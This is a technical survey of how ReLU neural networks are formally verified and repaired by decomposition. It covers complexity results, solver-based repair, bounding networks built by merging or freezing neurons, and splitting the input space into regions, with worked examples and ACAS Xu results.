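# Decomposing neural networks to verify and repair them: smaller approximations, input regions and one-vs-all classifiers

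## What verifying and repairing a network involves, and why size is the obstacle

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in some set, including untested inputs. Repairing a network that breaks the rule means changing it until it provably obeys the rule, while altering the rest of its behavior as little as possible. Both matter most where even a rare mistake would be serious, because testing cannot rule out mistakes. Both become much harder as the network grows, so some researchers have tried to work on smaller pieces instead.

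### Properties, counterexamples and verifiers

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. A hidden neuron in such a network forms a weighted sum of the values that feed into it, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs max(0, z), where z is the result. The neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. Here is a very small example, with one input x, two hidden neurons a and b, and one output y:

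a = max(0, x)  b = max(0, −x)  y = a + b

For positive x only a is on, and for negative x only b is on. The output y is the absolute value of x, so its graph is a straight line on each side of zero. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way, though a large one may have an enormous number of pieces. The example becomes a classifier if it labels an input "near" when y is at most 1.5 and "far" otherwise.

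A property is a rule of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". For example, "for every x between −1 and 1, y is at most 1.5" is true of the small network. If the range is widened to between −2 and 2, the property becomes false, because the input x = 2 breaks it. An input that breaks a property is called a counterexample. Local robustness is the property that the predicted class does not change within a given distance of a given input. At x = 1, the network is locally robust out to a distance of 0.4 but not 0.6, because it classifies x = 1.6 as "far".

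A verifier is a program that proves a property or finds a counterexample. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described an influential verifier for ReLU networks and proved its rules sound and complete. Their implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledged that rounding errors meant its soundness was not guaranteed.

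### Why exact verification is hard

Verification would be easy if an engineer knew which neurons were on. The network would reduce to a linear formula, and finding a counterexample would mean solving a linear program, which computers can do in polynomial time. But some ReLUs are undecided, meaning they are on for some inputs in the set and off for others. With n undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns to check. The small network has two neurons and therefore four patterns, although no input turns both neurons on. Katz and colleagues observed that general-purpose solvers do run into this exponential growth in practice.

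The problem is also NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)) equals 1 exactly when at least one of p, q and r is true, so one ReLU can check one clause. A network that adds up these expressions outputs the number of clauses only when its input satisfies the whole formula.

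Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in that proof and repaired them. One component of the original construction was meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it accepted every value in between. They also used the on/off pattern of the neurons as the quickly checkable solution, where Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself. As a result, verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. Strictly, the NP-complete task is finding a counterexample, while the complementary task of proving that none exists is coNP-complete.

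Verification is hard even for simple architectures. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) establishes NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1, where all the difficulty has to come from depth. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the number of linear pieces in a network. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, there are at most on the order of n^(hd) pieces, so adding inputs or layers raises the exponent. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the bound is about 10⁴ with two inputs and 10²⁰ with ten.

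Froese and colleagues also concluded that going through the pieces one at a time is essentially the best possible method, but they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted it with algorithms slightly faster than exponential. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds of this kind still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, if an older, weaker conjecture is true. So nobody has shown that 2ⁿ steps are unavoidable. However, NP-completeness never depended on the refuted hypothesis, and the known improvement is too small to make large networks easy to verify.

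Practical verifiers try to avoid checking most of the cases, and interval bounds do this with the least computation. Starting from the range of each input, the verifier computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. For x between −1 and 1 in the small network, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the computed range for y is 0 to 2. The true maximum of y is 1, but interval arithmetic lets a and b reach their maxima together, which no input can make them do. Because 2 exceeds 1.5, the bound can't prove the true property "y is at most 1.5". The method is therefore sound but incomplete. Interval bounds also reduce the number of cases, because a neuron is no longer undecided if the range of its z is entirely above or below zero.

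Branch-and-bound restores completeness by splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that Reluplex and several other verifiers are versions of this procedure. The verifier tracks the margin by which the property holds, here 1.5 − y. It discards any part of the input set where a lower bound on the margin is positive, stops if it finds an actual input with a negative margin, and splits whatever remains, either by dividing the input range or by treating one ReLU's on and off cases separately. In the small network, one split is enough. For x between 0 and 1, b is 0 and y is at most 1, and the other half is symmetrical, so the property holds. Good bounds greatly reduce the number of splits needed. To prove one property on 41 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from the drone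 collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues needed about 37,000 splits per network on average, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off combinations. Their verifier ran out of time on four more networks for the same property. Verifiers have improved a lot since, though the worst case remains.

### Why repair is harder still

Verifying a network means determining whether a bad input exists. To repair the network, we have to find weights for which there is no such input, so each candidate repair must itself be verified in full.

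Suppose the small network must satisfy "y is at most 1.5 for every x between −2 and 2", which it currently breaks. Write its output as y = wa + vb + c, with w = v = 1 and c = 0. If an engineer may change only w, no repair exists, because x = −2 gives y = 2 whatever w is. If the engineer may change only c, setting c = −0.5 provably satisfies the property and leaves the classifier usable, since it relabels only the inputs whose distance from zero is more than 1.5 and at most 2, all of which the property required to change. Setting c = −10 is also a provably correct repair, but it makes the classifier unusable by labelling every input within 11.5 of zero "near".

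Questions of the form "is there a choice that works for every case?" belong to a complexity class called Σ₂ (Sigma-2), one level above NP. Researchers widely believe that Σ₂-complete problems would stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that finding weights that make a ReLU network locally robust at even a single input is Σ₂-complete when inputs have a fixed number of digits. Attacking the network at that input is only NP-complete.

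The exact complexity of repair depends on which values the new weights may take. Wurm (2026) analyzed repair with a limit on how many weights may change in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. If the new values come from a finite grid, the problem lies in Σ₂. If they may be any real numbers, the only known upper bound is a class defined by formulas over the real numbers, because an unknown weight multiplies an unknown neuron value, which makes the constraints nonlinear. Wurm conjectures that each version is as hard as any problem in its class, but has not proved this for either.

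Narrower versions of repair can be much easier. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reduces the repair of one layer at finitely many chosen inputs to a linear program, after rewriting the network so that the change cannot switch neurons on or off. Using interval bounds to guide the changes also saves work. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* to stop networks from treating otherwise identical people differently, and reported that the repair generalized to as much as 93.16% of the input space.

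### Exact repair with a solver

In *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, Cohen and Stricman (2022) attempted the full problem, for all inputs in a region and without approximation. They used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. They kept most weights at their trained values and used the solver to search for values of the remaining one or two that made the network assign a required class everywhere within a given distance of a point. To limit damage to the network's other classifications, they added the correct labels of the training points as soft constraints and required at least a chosen number of them to hold.

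They repaired two small classifiers, each with two inputs and two classes. One had four hidden neurons and 22 parameters (weights and biases), and the other had twenty hidden neurons and 162 parameters. For comparison, they also ran a loop that verified the network and, if it failed, retrained it after adding 200 points from the offending region and 200 from the training data, for up to 20 tries. The accuracy figures below are weighted averages over training data, test data and random points labeled by the original network, so they mix correctness with agreement with the original.

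| Network | Region to repair | Before | Best solver repair | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 parameters | around (50, −15) | 99.51% | 99.26% | 97.27% |
| 22 parameters | around (7, −15) | 99.51% | 99.32% | 96.45% |
| 22 parameters | both | 99.51% | 97.35% | 94.57% |
| 162 parameters | around (30, 6) | 100% | 99.50% | 97.35% |
| 162 parameters | around (−7.5, −30) | 100% | 99.75% | 97.83% |
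| 162 parameters | both | 100% | 99.56% | 96.07% |

The solver was more accurate than retraining in every row, but the comparison favors it. Each solver figure is the best of many trials, chosen by the same accuracy measure the table reports, while each retraining figure comes from a single run that Cohen and Stricman say they could have tuned further. Most solver repairs were far worse than the best ones. When the solver could change two weights and barely had to match the training labels, its repairs of the region around (50, −15) all provably satisfied the property, but their accuracy averaged 66% and fell as low as 34%.

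Retraining took a few tens of seconds at most. Exact repair took much longer, even though these networks are tiny by practical standards. For the region around (50, −15), trying each weight of the 22-parameter network on its own took about 400 seconds of solver time across all settings of the soft constraints. Trying every pair took about 92,000 seconds, or more than 25 hours, but freeing the second weight raised the best accuracy from 86.95% to 99.26%. The larger network has 13,041 pairs of parameters, compared with 231 in the smaller one. That was too many to try, so Cohen and Stricman built pairs only from the best single-weight repairs. The solver's underlying method can also take time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

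### Proof devices and replacements

Cohen and Stricman end by suggesting ways to reduce the size of the problem, none of which they tested. One is to approximate the large network with a smaller one. Another is to partition the input space, for example by training a simpler model for each part. A third is to partition the output space with one-vs-all classification, which replaces a single multi-class network with one binary classifier per class, each separating its class from all the others.

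Decomposing a network can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. A network with 40 undecided ReLUs has about 1.1 trillion on/off patterns, while ten pieces with four undecided ReLUs each have 160 in total. The reduction is useful only if the results for the pieces can be combined into a result for the network people actually use, which depends on what happens to the pieces afterward.

A piece can be used only in a proof, while the original network stays deployed. For example, suppose we want to prove that the small network's output, |x|, stays at or below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. The constant 1 approximates the network very poorly, but it is enough for the proof because |x| never exceeds 1 on that range. A bound that is too loose, such as the constant 2, would make the proof attempt fail but would not affect the deployed network.

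A piece can also be deployed in the original's place. Suppose someone trains a one-neuron substitute, y = max(0, x), which matches the small network on every positive input. The substitute satisfies "y is at most 1.5 for every x between −2 and 1", but the original violates it by outputting 2 at x = −2. A proof of this property therefore applies to the network in use only if the substitute is deployed, and the substitute may not do the original's job, since it outputs 0 for every negative input.

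The same split of the inputs can either preserve the original network or replace it. Checking positive and negative inputs separately, as branch-and-bound does, leaves the small network unchanged and loses nothing. Training a new network for each half replaces the small network with two new functions, either of which may differ from the original anywhere in its half. Cohen and Stricman's suggestions for regions and one-vs-all classifiers are replacements because both involve training new models. Their smaller approximating network could fall into either category, depending on whether it has a proven bound on its difference from the original and on which of the two networks is used.

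## The case for proving properties on a smaller bounding network

A bounding network is a smaller network whose output is provably never below the original's. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) uses such networks to verify properties of the original. Let N be the original network and N̄ the smaller one, so that N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x. If a verifier proves that N̄(x) ≤ c for every input in some set, then N(x) ≤ c on that set too. The verifier runs only on the smaller network, and even a modest reduction in size might save a lot of work.

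An upper bound c proved for the smaller network N̄ also holds for the original network N, but a counterexample found on N̄ must be tested on N, because an input that pushes N̄ above c may leave N well below it.

The argument also covers only upper bounds on a single output, but many other properties can be written that way by adding a little to the network. Suppose a classifier must score class A at least as high as classes B and C. An engineer can add the output ReLU(B − A) + ReLU(C − A), where ReLU(z) means max(0, z). This output is zero when neither B nor C scores higher than A and positive otherwise, so the property becomes "the new output is at most 0".

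### Merging two neurons

Here is a network with two inputs, a between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1:

p = ReLU(a − 2b)  q = ReLU(−a + 3b)  y = 2p + q

Its largest output is 4, which it reaches at a = 2 and b = 0.

To merge p and q into one neuron r, we give r the larger of the two incoming weights from each input and the sum of the two outgoing weights. The weights from a are 1 and −1, so r gets 1. The weights from b are −2 and 3, so r gets 3. Their outgoing weights, 2 and 1, sum to 3. The merged network computes 3·ReLU(a + 3b).

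This network can never output less than the original. Since a and b are never negative, larger weights can't produce a smaller sum, so r is at least as large as both p and q. Therefore 2p + q ≤ 2r + r = 3r. This argument fails if a or b can be negative. For example, at a = −1 and b = 0, the original would output 1 and the merged network 0. Neurons beyond the first hidden layer receive only ReLU outputs, which are never negative. If the network's own inputs can be negative, an engineer can shift each input's range to start at zero and adjust the biases to match.

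The merged network's maximum is 15, at a = 2 and b = 1. A verifier can therefore prove y ≤ 20 by examining one neuron instead of two, and the result holds for the original network. The original also satisfies y ≤ 10, but the verifier returns a spurious counterexample such as (2, 1), where the merged network outputs 15 and the original outputs 1.

### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

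Taking the larger incoming weights worked because raising p or q raises y. If the output were 2p − q, raising q would lower it, so a safe merger would have to make q smaller. In a deeper network, one neuron can raise the output through one later neuron and lower it through another. Elboher and colleagues therefore copy neurons before merging any, until each copy either only raises the output or only lowers it.

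The method first replaces each hidden neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones. Then, working backward from the output, the method divides each copy again, so that one part feeds only neurons that raise the final output when their values increase, and the other feeds only neurons that lower it. Every outgoing connection belongs to exactly one copy, so the enlarged network computes the same function as the original.

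Each neuron now belongs to one of four groups, and two neurons may merge if they share a layer and a group. The merged neuron takes the larger incoming weights if the group raises the output and the smaller ones if the group lowers it. In both cases, it takes the sum of the outgoing weights.

Copying neurons can quadruple the size of the network, but merging can then reduce each hidden layer to four neurons or fewer. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers. Copying can raise that to 1,200, and full merging then cuts it to at most 24.

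### Refining after a spurious counterexample

When the verifier returns a counterexample, the program runs the original network on it, which takes almost no time. If the original violates the property too, the property is false and the program stops. Otherwise the program splits a merged neuron and verifies again. After each split, the new network's output lies between the outputs of the original and the previous network, so it is still a valid bound. If the underlying verifier always gives an answer, the process must end, because after finitely many splits no merged neurons remain.

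Elboher and colleagues split off the original neuron that the merger distorted most at the spurious counterexample. To measure the distortion, they multiply the change in each of a neuron's incoming weights by the change in the neuron's value, and take the largest product. In one of their examples, three merged neurons would have had the values 1, 4 and 2 at the counterexample, while the merged neuron has the value 4. Their largest products are 9, 0 and 4, so the first neuron leaves the group and the other two stay together.

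The two-neuron network above allows only one split, which restores p and q. So for the property y ≤ 10, the verifier solves the merged network and then has to solve the whole original too. A spurious counterexample also doesn't mean that the property is true. For example, y ≤ 3 is false because (2, 0) gives 4, but the verifier may return the spurious point (2, 1) first.

### The ACAS Xu experiments

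Elboher and colleagues added their method to Marabou, a sound and complete verifier developed from Reluplex, and tested it on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network scores five turning advisories for a drone and selects the one with the lowest score.

They first compared two ways to start, which were merging as far as possible and stopping as soon as one of a set of sample inputs broke the property on the merged network. They expected stopping early to be faster because it should need fewer refinements, but full merging was almost always faster. They guess that Marabou solves very coarse networks so quickly that the extra rounds add little time.

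They then compared full merging with Marabou on its own, allowing 20 hours per query. One set of 90 queries checked two properties specific to collision avoidance on every network. A second set of 900 queries checked local robustness at 20 points per network, letting each input vary by up to 0.1.

| | 90 collision-avoidance queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
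| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time for Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of the final merged network | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

The medians cover only queries that both methods solved, which makes merging look better than it was in the right-hand column. There it was hundreds of times faster on a typical query, but it failed on 95 queries, while Marabou alone failed on 7. Someone with spare computers could run both methods in parallel and take whichever answer came first.

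The robustness queries also suited the method. Elboher and colleagues asked only whether the runner-up advisory could overtake the winner, and they chose points where the winner led by a wide margin, which leaves room for a loose bound. On the collision-avoidance queries, the average final network was larger than the original, which had 310 neurons (300 hidden, plus inputs and outputs). It was still much smaller than the fully copied network, which may be why it was easier for Marabou to verify.

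### Freezing neurons instead of merging them

Merging two neurons distorts a network badly when their weights are very different, as those of p and q are. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) adds an alternative called Freeze, which replaces a neuron with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound if the neuron raises the output, or its lower bound if the neuron lowers it. The next layer's biases then absorb the constant.

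In the example, p can never exceed 2. Freezing it at 2 gives the bounding network 4 + ReLU(−a + 3b), whose maximum is 7. This network has one neuron, like the merged one, but its maximum is low enough to prove y ≤ 10 without refinement. Freezing q at its upper bound of 3 also gives a maximum of 7. So does freezing both, which amounts to ordinary interval arithmetic. In this small case, the bounding method that needs the least computation does better than merging, because merging discards information about the range of each neuron.

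Liu and colleagues estimate how much accuracy each possible merger or freeze would lose, and apply the one with the smallest estimated loss. They also reduce the initial copying. A positive connection to a neuron that raises the output has the same effect on the output as a negative connection to a neuron that lowers it, so one copy of a neuron can keep both connections. Two groups of neurons are then enough, so the network at most doubles in size.

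Liu and colleagues' method has to undo these steps in a suitable order. Suppose two neurons feed two others in the next layer, the first with weights 1 and 0 and the second with weights 0 and 1. Merging the later pair first, and then the earlier pair, gives a connection of weight 2. Merging the earlier pair first gives weight 1. Both results are valid bounds, but the networks differ. Reversing steps out of order can produce a network that no longer bounds the original. The method therefore records which steps depend on which, and reverses a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

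Liu and colleagues tested robustness on a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, using MNIST images and a limit of 10 hours per query. At the largest perturbation, Marabou alone solved 7 of 25 queries and their method solved 20. At the smallest, both solved all 25, but their method averaged 100 seconds and Marabou alone averaged 60. On a network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons for classifying small color photographs, Marabou solved 16 of 48 queries alone and 34 with merging and freezing. With a different verifier, Planet, the count rose from 1 to 21. These are large gains on hard queries, but both verifiers rely mainly on constraint solving. They did not test the method with verifiers that work mainly by propagating bounds, which already use their own approximations of the network's computation.

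### Choosing which neurons to merge

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, avoided sorting by giving each weight of the merged neuron a range, from the smallest original weight to the largest. For outgoing weights, both ends are multiplied by the number of merged neurons, because one neuron now replaces them all. In the example, r would have an incoming weight between −1 and 1 from a, another between −2 and 3 from b, and an outgoing weight between 2 and 4. The output then lies between 0 and 20. This upper bound is looser than the 15 obtained by sorting and merging, but the method also gives a lower bound.

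They chose the neurons to merge at random and computed the output range with a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which combine linear constraints with yes-or-no variables. On one ACAS Xu network, the solver finished only with merging, but two random choices that produced networks of the same size could give upper bounds differing by a factor of two. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, objected that no one could judge the technique's usefulness from a single experiment on a toy network with no comparison to other methods. The objection is fair, but the difference in bounds does show that the choice of neurons matters.

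In *DeepAbstract*, Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) ran a network on a sample of inputs, recorded every neuron's values, and used a standard clustering algorithm to group neurons in the same layer that responded alike. One representative from each group kept its own incoming weights and took over the outgoing weights of the others.

The merged network approximates the original but does not bound it. If p represented both neurons in the example, the merged network would compute 3·ReLU(a − 2b). It would output 6 at (2, 0), where the original gives 4, and 0 at (0, 1), where the original gives 3. Clustering would be unlikely to group two such different neurons, but merging similar ones still produces small errors in both directions. To make a proof about the merged network hold for the original, Ashok and colleagues widen the verifier's bounds at each layer by the distance between each neuron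 and its representative.

They tested this on 200 images and a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 300 neurons, using DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier. On the original network, DeepPoly proved robustness for 197 images in 48 minutes. After they removed 14.7% of the neurons, the whole procedure proved robustness for 195 images in 36 minutes. With 18.1% removed, the number fell to 63, and with 19.4% removed, it fell to zero. DeepPoly still proved the smallest network itself robust for 196 images, but the extra widening had become too large for any of those proofs to apply to the original network.

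The guarantee also has a gap, because Ashok and colleagues measure the distance between neurons on the sampled inputs, while a robustness proof has to cover every input near them. The neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(5x) agree at x = 0 but differ by 4 at x = 1, so a distance of zero measured at the sample point can't justify a proof about all x between −1 and 1. A sound version needs distances that hold over the whole region. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) likewise distinguishes merging by weights, which can give guarantees for any input, from merging by data, which relies on later inputs resembling the sample. Ashok and colleagues also suggest deploying the merged network itself, which would make it a substitute for the original, like a pruned or quantized network.

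### Adjusting the property as well as the network

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, tried to rule out spurious counterexamples by raising the threshold. If merging increases the output by at least d at every input in the set, then proving N̄(x) ≤ c + d for the merged network is enough to prove N(x) ≤ c for the original. They compute d by subtracting an upper bound on the original network's output from a lower bound on the merged network's output, and use zero if the result is negative.

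In the example, the network has one input x between 20 and 21, two hidden neurons with values 10x and x, and output weights 3 and 4. Its output is between 680 and 714. The merged network computes 70x, which is between 1,400 and 1,470. The older method cannot use the merged network to prove that the output is at most 800, so it restores the original network and takes longer than direct verification would have. The new method computes d = 1,400 − 714 = 686 and raises the threshold from 800 to 1,486. The merged network's output always stays below this new threshold.

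However, to compute d, the program had to find the upper bound of 714, which is already below 800 and so proves the property without a merged network. The same holds whenever the merged network satisfies a threshold raised in this way. Let u be the upper bound on the original network's output and l the lower bound on the merged network's output, so the threshold rises from c to c + l − u. The merged network's output is never below l, so it can satisfy the raised threshold only if u ≤ c, which already proves the property. Raising the threshold can still help when the property is false, because it can help the verifier avoid spurious counterexamples and find a real one.

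The experiments fit this reading. Cohen and colleagues compared their method with the original merging method on ACAS Xu and three digit classifiers. Their method finished 2,674 queries and the original finished 1,618, although on the deepest digit classifier theirs finished fewer, 529 against 595. Among queries that both methods finished, theirs needed fewer refinement steps on 469 and more on 80. On ACAS Xu, the result depended on how the program computed its bounds. With simple interval arithmetic, the new method finished 397 queries, the same number as the old one, but with a tighter technique that tracks how neurons depend on the inputs, it finished 851. Much of the improvement may therefore come from computing good bounds on the original network. Comparing the full method with a check that uses only those bounds would show how much the merged network added.

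### Reusing work between rounds

After each refinement, the original method solves the new network from scratch, even though it differs from the previous one by only a few neurons. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse part of the earlier search. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists with the merged neuron r switched on. After r splits back into p and q, no counterexample can exist with both p and q on, because any such input would also have switched r on and produced an output at least as high. The verifier can skip that case only if it has made matching choices for the other relevant neurons, which it checks first.

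On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, this technique reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 and the average number of search states by 21.5%. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, and bookkeeping took nearly a tenth of the running time. The improvement is modest, and the number of refinement rounds stayed about the same. The technique also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas plain merging works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

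### Proofs that another program can check

Merging adds code that could contain mistakes, and verifiers already have bugs and rounding errors. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Such proofs can be enormous, because they may have to cover every case the verifier examined. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose dividing the proof in two. One part shows that the small network satisfies the property, and the other shows that the small network bounds the original.

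The 2025 paper merges neurons with CORA, a toolbox that removes neurons with similar ranges and adds their possible contribution to the next layer as an interval. In the running example, removing q would leave y = 2p + [0, 3], which is at most 7. To check the second part of the proof, a program only needs to confirm, layer by layer, that the remaining weights match the original's and that each interval is wide enough. This should be far easier than repeating the verifier's search. The main algorithm tries to write a proof only after ordinary verification succeeds, so it skips networks that turn out to be too coarse. The paper gives the rules and a worked example but no implementation, so the expected reduction in proof size has not been measured.

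*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses bounding networks to find explanations. An explanation here is a set of input features that fixes the predicted class however the other features vary within a given limit. When the program refines a network, it may merge only neurons that it merged in the coarser version. Otherwise, the larger network might merge different neurons and might not be more accurate everywhere.

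### When refinement rebuilds most of the network

A valid bounding network's loss of fidelity affects only the proof, so a loose bound only makes verification slower. Each spurious counterexample requires another round of splitting and solving, and in bad cases the whole process takes longer than verifying the original network directly.

Proving a bound tends to take the most work when the threshold is close to the network's true maximum. To prove y ≤ 4 in the two-neuron example, the program needs a bounding network that outputs exactly 4 at (2, 0), so it must undo any merger that raises the output there. Compact networks are also difficult because they contain few neurons that resemble each other. In digit classifiers with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the same shape as an ACAS Xu network, Ashok and colleagues could remove 5.7% of the neurons while losing at most 1% accuracy. With six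 layers of 1,000, they could remove 61.7%. Accuracy on test images is a weaker requirement than a proven bound, but the trend suggests that merging helps most on wide networks.

Liu and colleagues reran the original method on ACAS Xu with a one-hour limit and recorded how many hidden neurons remained when it succeeded. Each row covers 900 robustness queries, and the original networks have 300 hidden neurons.

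| Perturbation | Solved by full merging | Average hidden neurons left | Solved by merging and freezing | Average hidden neurons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 884 | 828 | 888 | 271 |
| 0.02 | 731 | 824 | 881 | 210 |
| 0.03 | 368 | 784 | 893 | 212 |
| 0.04 | 233 | 684 | 886 | 229 |

Under the original method, the average final network was more than twice the size of the network it was meant to simplify. Refinement had restored over half of the 1,200 copies that sorting can create. The average falls in the lower rows probably because the method solved only the easier queries there. The cautious start, which Elboher and colleagues had found slower, did better here and solved 327 queries at the largest perturbation, but its final networks were even larger.

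Merging and freezing avoided most of this growth but still needed 70% to 90% as many hidden neurons as the original. The table shows that freezing improves greatly on merging. Liu and colleagues did not include Marabou alone in this comparison, so the table does not show whether either one beats direct verification on networks this compact.

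## The case for checking one network region by region

A bounding network makes verification easier by simplifying the network, but a verifier can also keep the original network and divide the input space into regions. Each region is usually a box that sets a range for each input. If the verifier proves the property on every region, and the regions together cover the whole input set, the property holds on the whole set. The division is only part of the proof, so it doesn't reduce fidelity, unlike training a separate network for each region.

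### Why smaller regions give tighter bounds

Here is a network with one input x between 0 and 2:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays there. Suppose we want to prove that f is never below −0.5. Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it puts f between −1 and 2. The lower bound of −1 is too low to prove the property because it combines neuron values that no single input can produce.

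We can now split the range at x = 1. On the left half, the first neuron is between 0 and 1 and the second is always 0, so f is at least 0. On the right half, the first neuron is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so f is at least 0. Both halves satisfy the property, which proves it for the whole range.

Proving an upper bound can take more pieces. On the right half, interval arithmetic still gives an upper bound of 2 for f. If we cut that half into pieces of width w, the upper bound on each piece is 1 + w, so proving f ≤ 1.5 takes two pieces and proving f ≤ 1.01 takes 100. It is also true that f ≤ 1, but no number of pieces is enough to prove it this way.

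Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) proved in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* that the error always shrinks in this way. If we cut every input's range into N equal parts, interval arithmetic overestimates the width of the output range by at most 2LW/N, where W is the width of the widest input range and L limits how fast the computed output range can widen as the input ranges widen. Splitting can therefore make the bounds as accurate as we like, but it may never settle a property whose threshold equals the network's true maximum.

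Their verifier, ReluVal, reduces the error further by recording each neuron's bounds as symbolic intervals, which are formulas in the inputs. On the right half of the example, both neurons are on, so f = x − (x − 1) = 1, which proves f ≤ 1. If a neuron is undecided, ReluVal has to replace at least part of its formula with plain numbers and loses some of this precision. Splitting therefore helps both by narrowing the ranges and by leaving fewer neurons undecided.

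### Choosing which input to split

With several inputs, a verifier must also choose which one to split. Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a toy steering network whose inputs are a distance d between 4 and 6 and an angle a between 1 and 5. Both of its hidden neurons are always on, and its output is (2d + 3a) − (d + a). The property to prove is that the output is at most 20, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 22. Halving the range of d gives upper bounds of 20 and 21, so the property is still unproven. Halving the range of a instead gives 16 and 20, which proves it.

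ReluVal chooses which input to split by estimating how strongly each input affects the output and multiplying that by the width of the input's range. The toy network's output simplifies to d + 2a, so the distance scores 1 × 2 = 2 and the angle scores 2 × 4 = 8, and ReluVal would split the angle. If the output can only rise, or only fall, as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range and doesn't split it. Before each split, it runs the network on a sample point, usually the middle of the region, in case that point is a counterexample.

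Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex on 15 properties of the ACAS Xu networks. ReluVal needed about four hours for one property on which Reluplex had run out of time after more than five days. They report an average speedup of 200 times, but the speedup varied widely between properties. One property took Reluplex 43 minutes and ReluVal a tenth of a second, while another took both about 33 hours. If we add up the times for all 15 properties, Reluplex took at least 8.5 times as long, which is far below the average speedup. Some of ReluVal's advantage probably came from hardware, since it can check regions on several processor cores at once.

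Region-by-region checking also gives useful results when the property is false. For one ACAS Xu property, ReluVal divided the range of distances to the other aircraft into 262,144 intervals and proved 163,915 of them safe. All the counterexamples were at distances above about 6,402, so an engineer would know which region needs repair.

### Checking regions in parallel

Each region's proof is independent of the others, so different processors can check different regions at the same time. This saves the most time when the regions are about equally hard to check. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, compare a split whose halves take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose halves take 150 and 160. Both splits take 310 seconds in total, but two processors finish the second in 160 seconds instead of 300.

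It is hard to predict how long a region will take, so the Split-and-Conquer algorithm gives Marabou a limited time to check each one. If Marabou runs out of time, the algorithm splits the region, usually into four, and gives each part a longer limit. The timed-out attempts are wasted, but each one leads to four new attempts, so when the property is true, fewer than a quarter of all attempts can time out. On five hard ACAS Xu queries, running time fell steadily as the number of parallel workers grew to more than 100.

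Split-and-Conquer can split either an input's range, as ReluVal does, or a neuron into its on and off cases. For neuron splits, it picks an undecided neuron whose range extends about equally far above and below zero, because the two cases are then more likely to be equally hard. It chooses only among the earliest undecided neurons, because fixing one of those tightens the bounds on more of the network.

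### Cutting where neurons switch

The split at x = 1 worked well in the first example because the second neuron switches on there. On each side of that point the network is linear, so it is easy to verify.

Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021), in *DISCO Verification*, divide the whole input set into such linear regions. Their program goes through the neurons in order and uses a solver to check whether each one can be on and whether it can be off within the current region. If both are possible, it splits the region in two. For the first example, it would find two regions, although two neurons have four possible on/off patterns.

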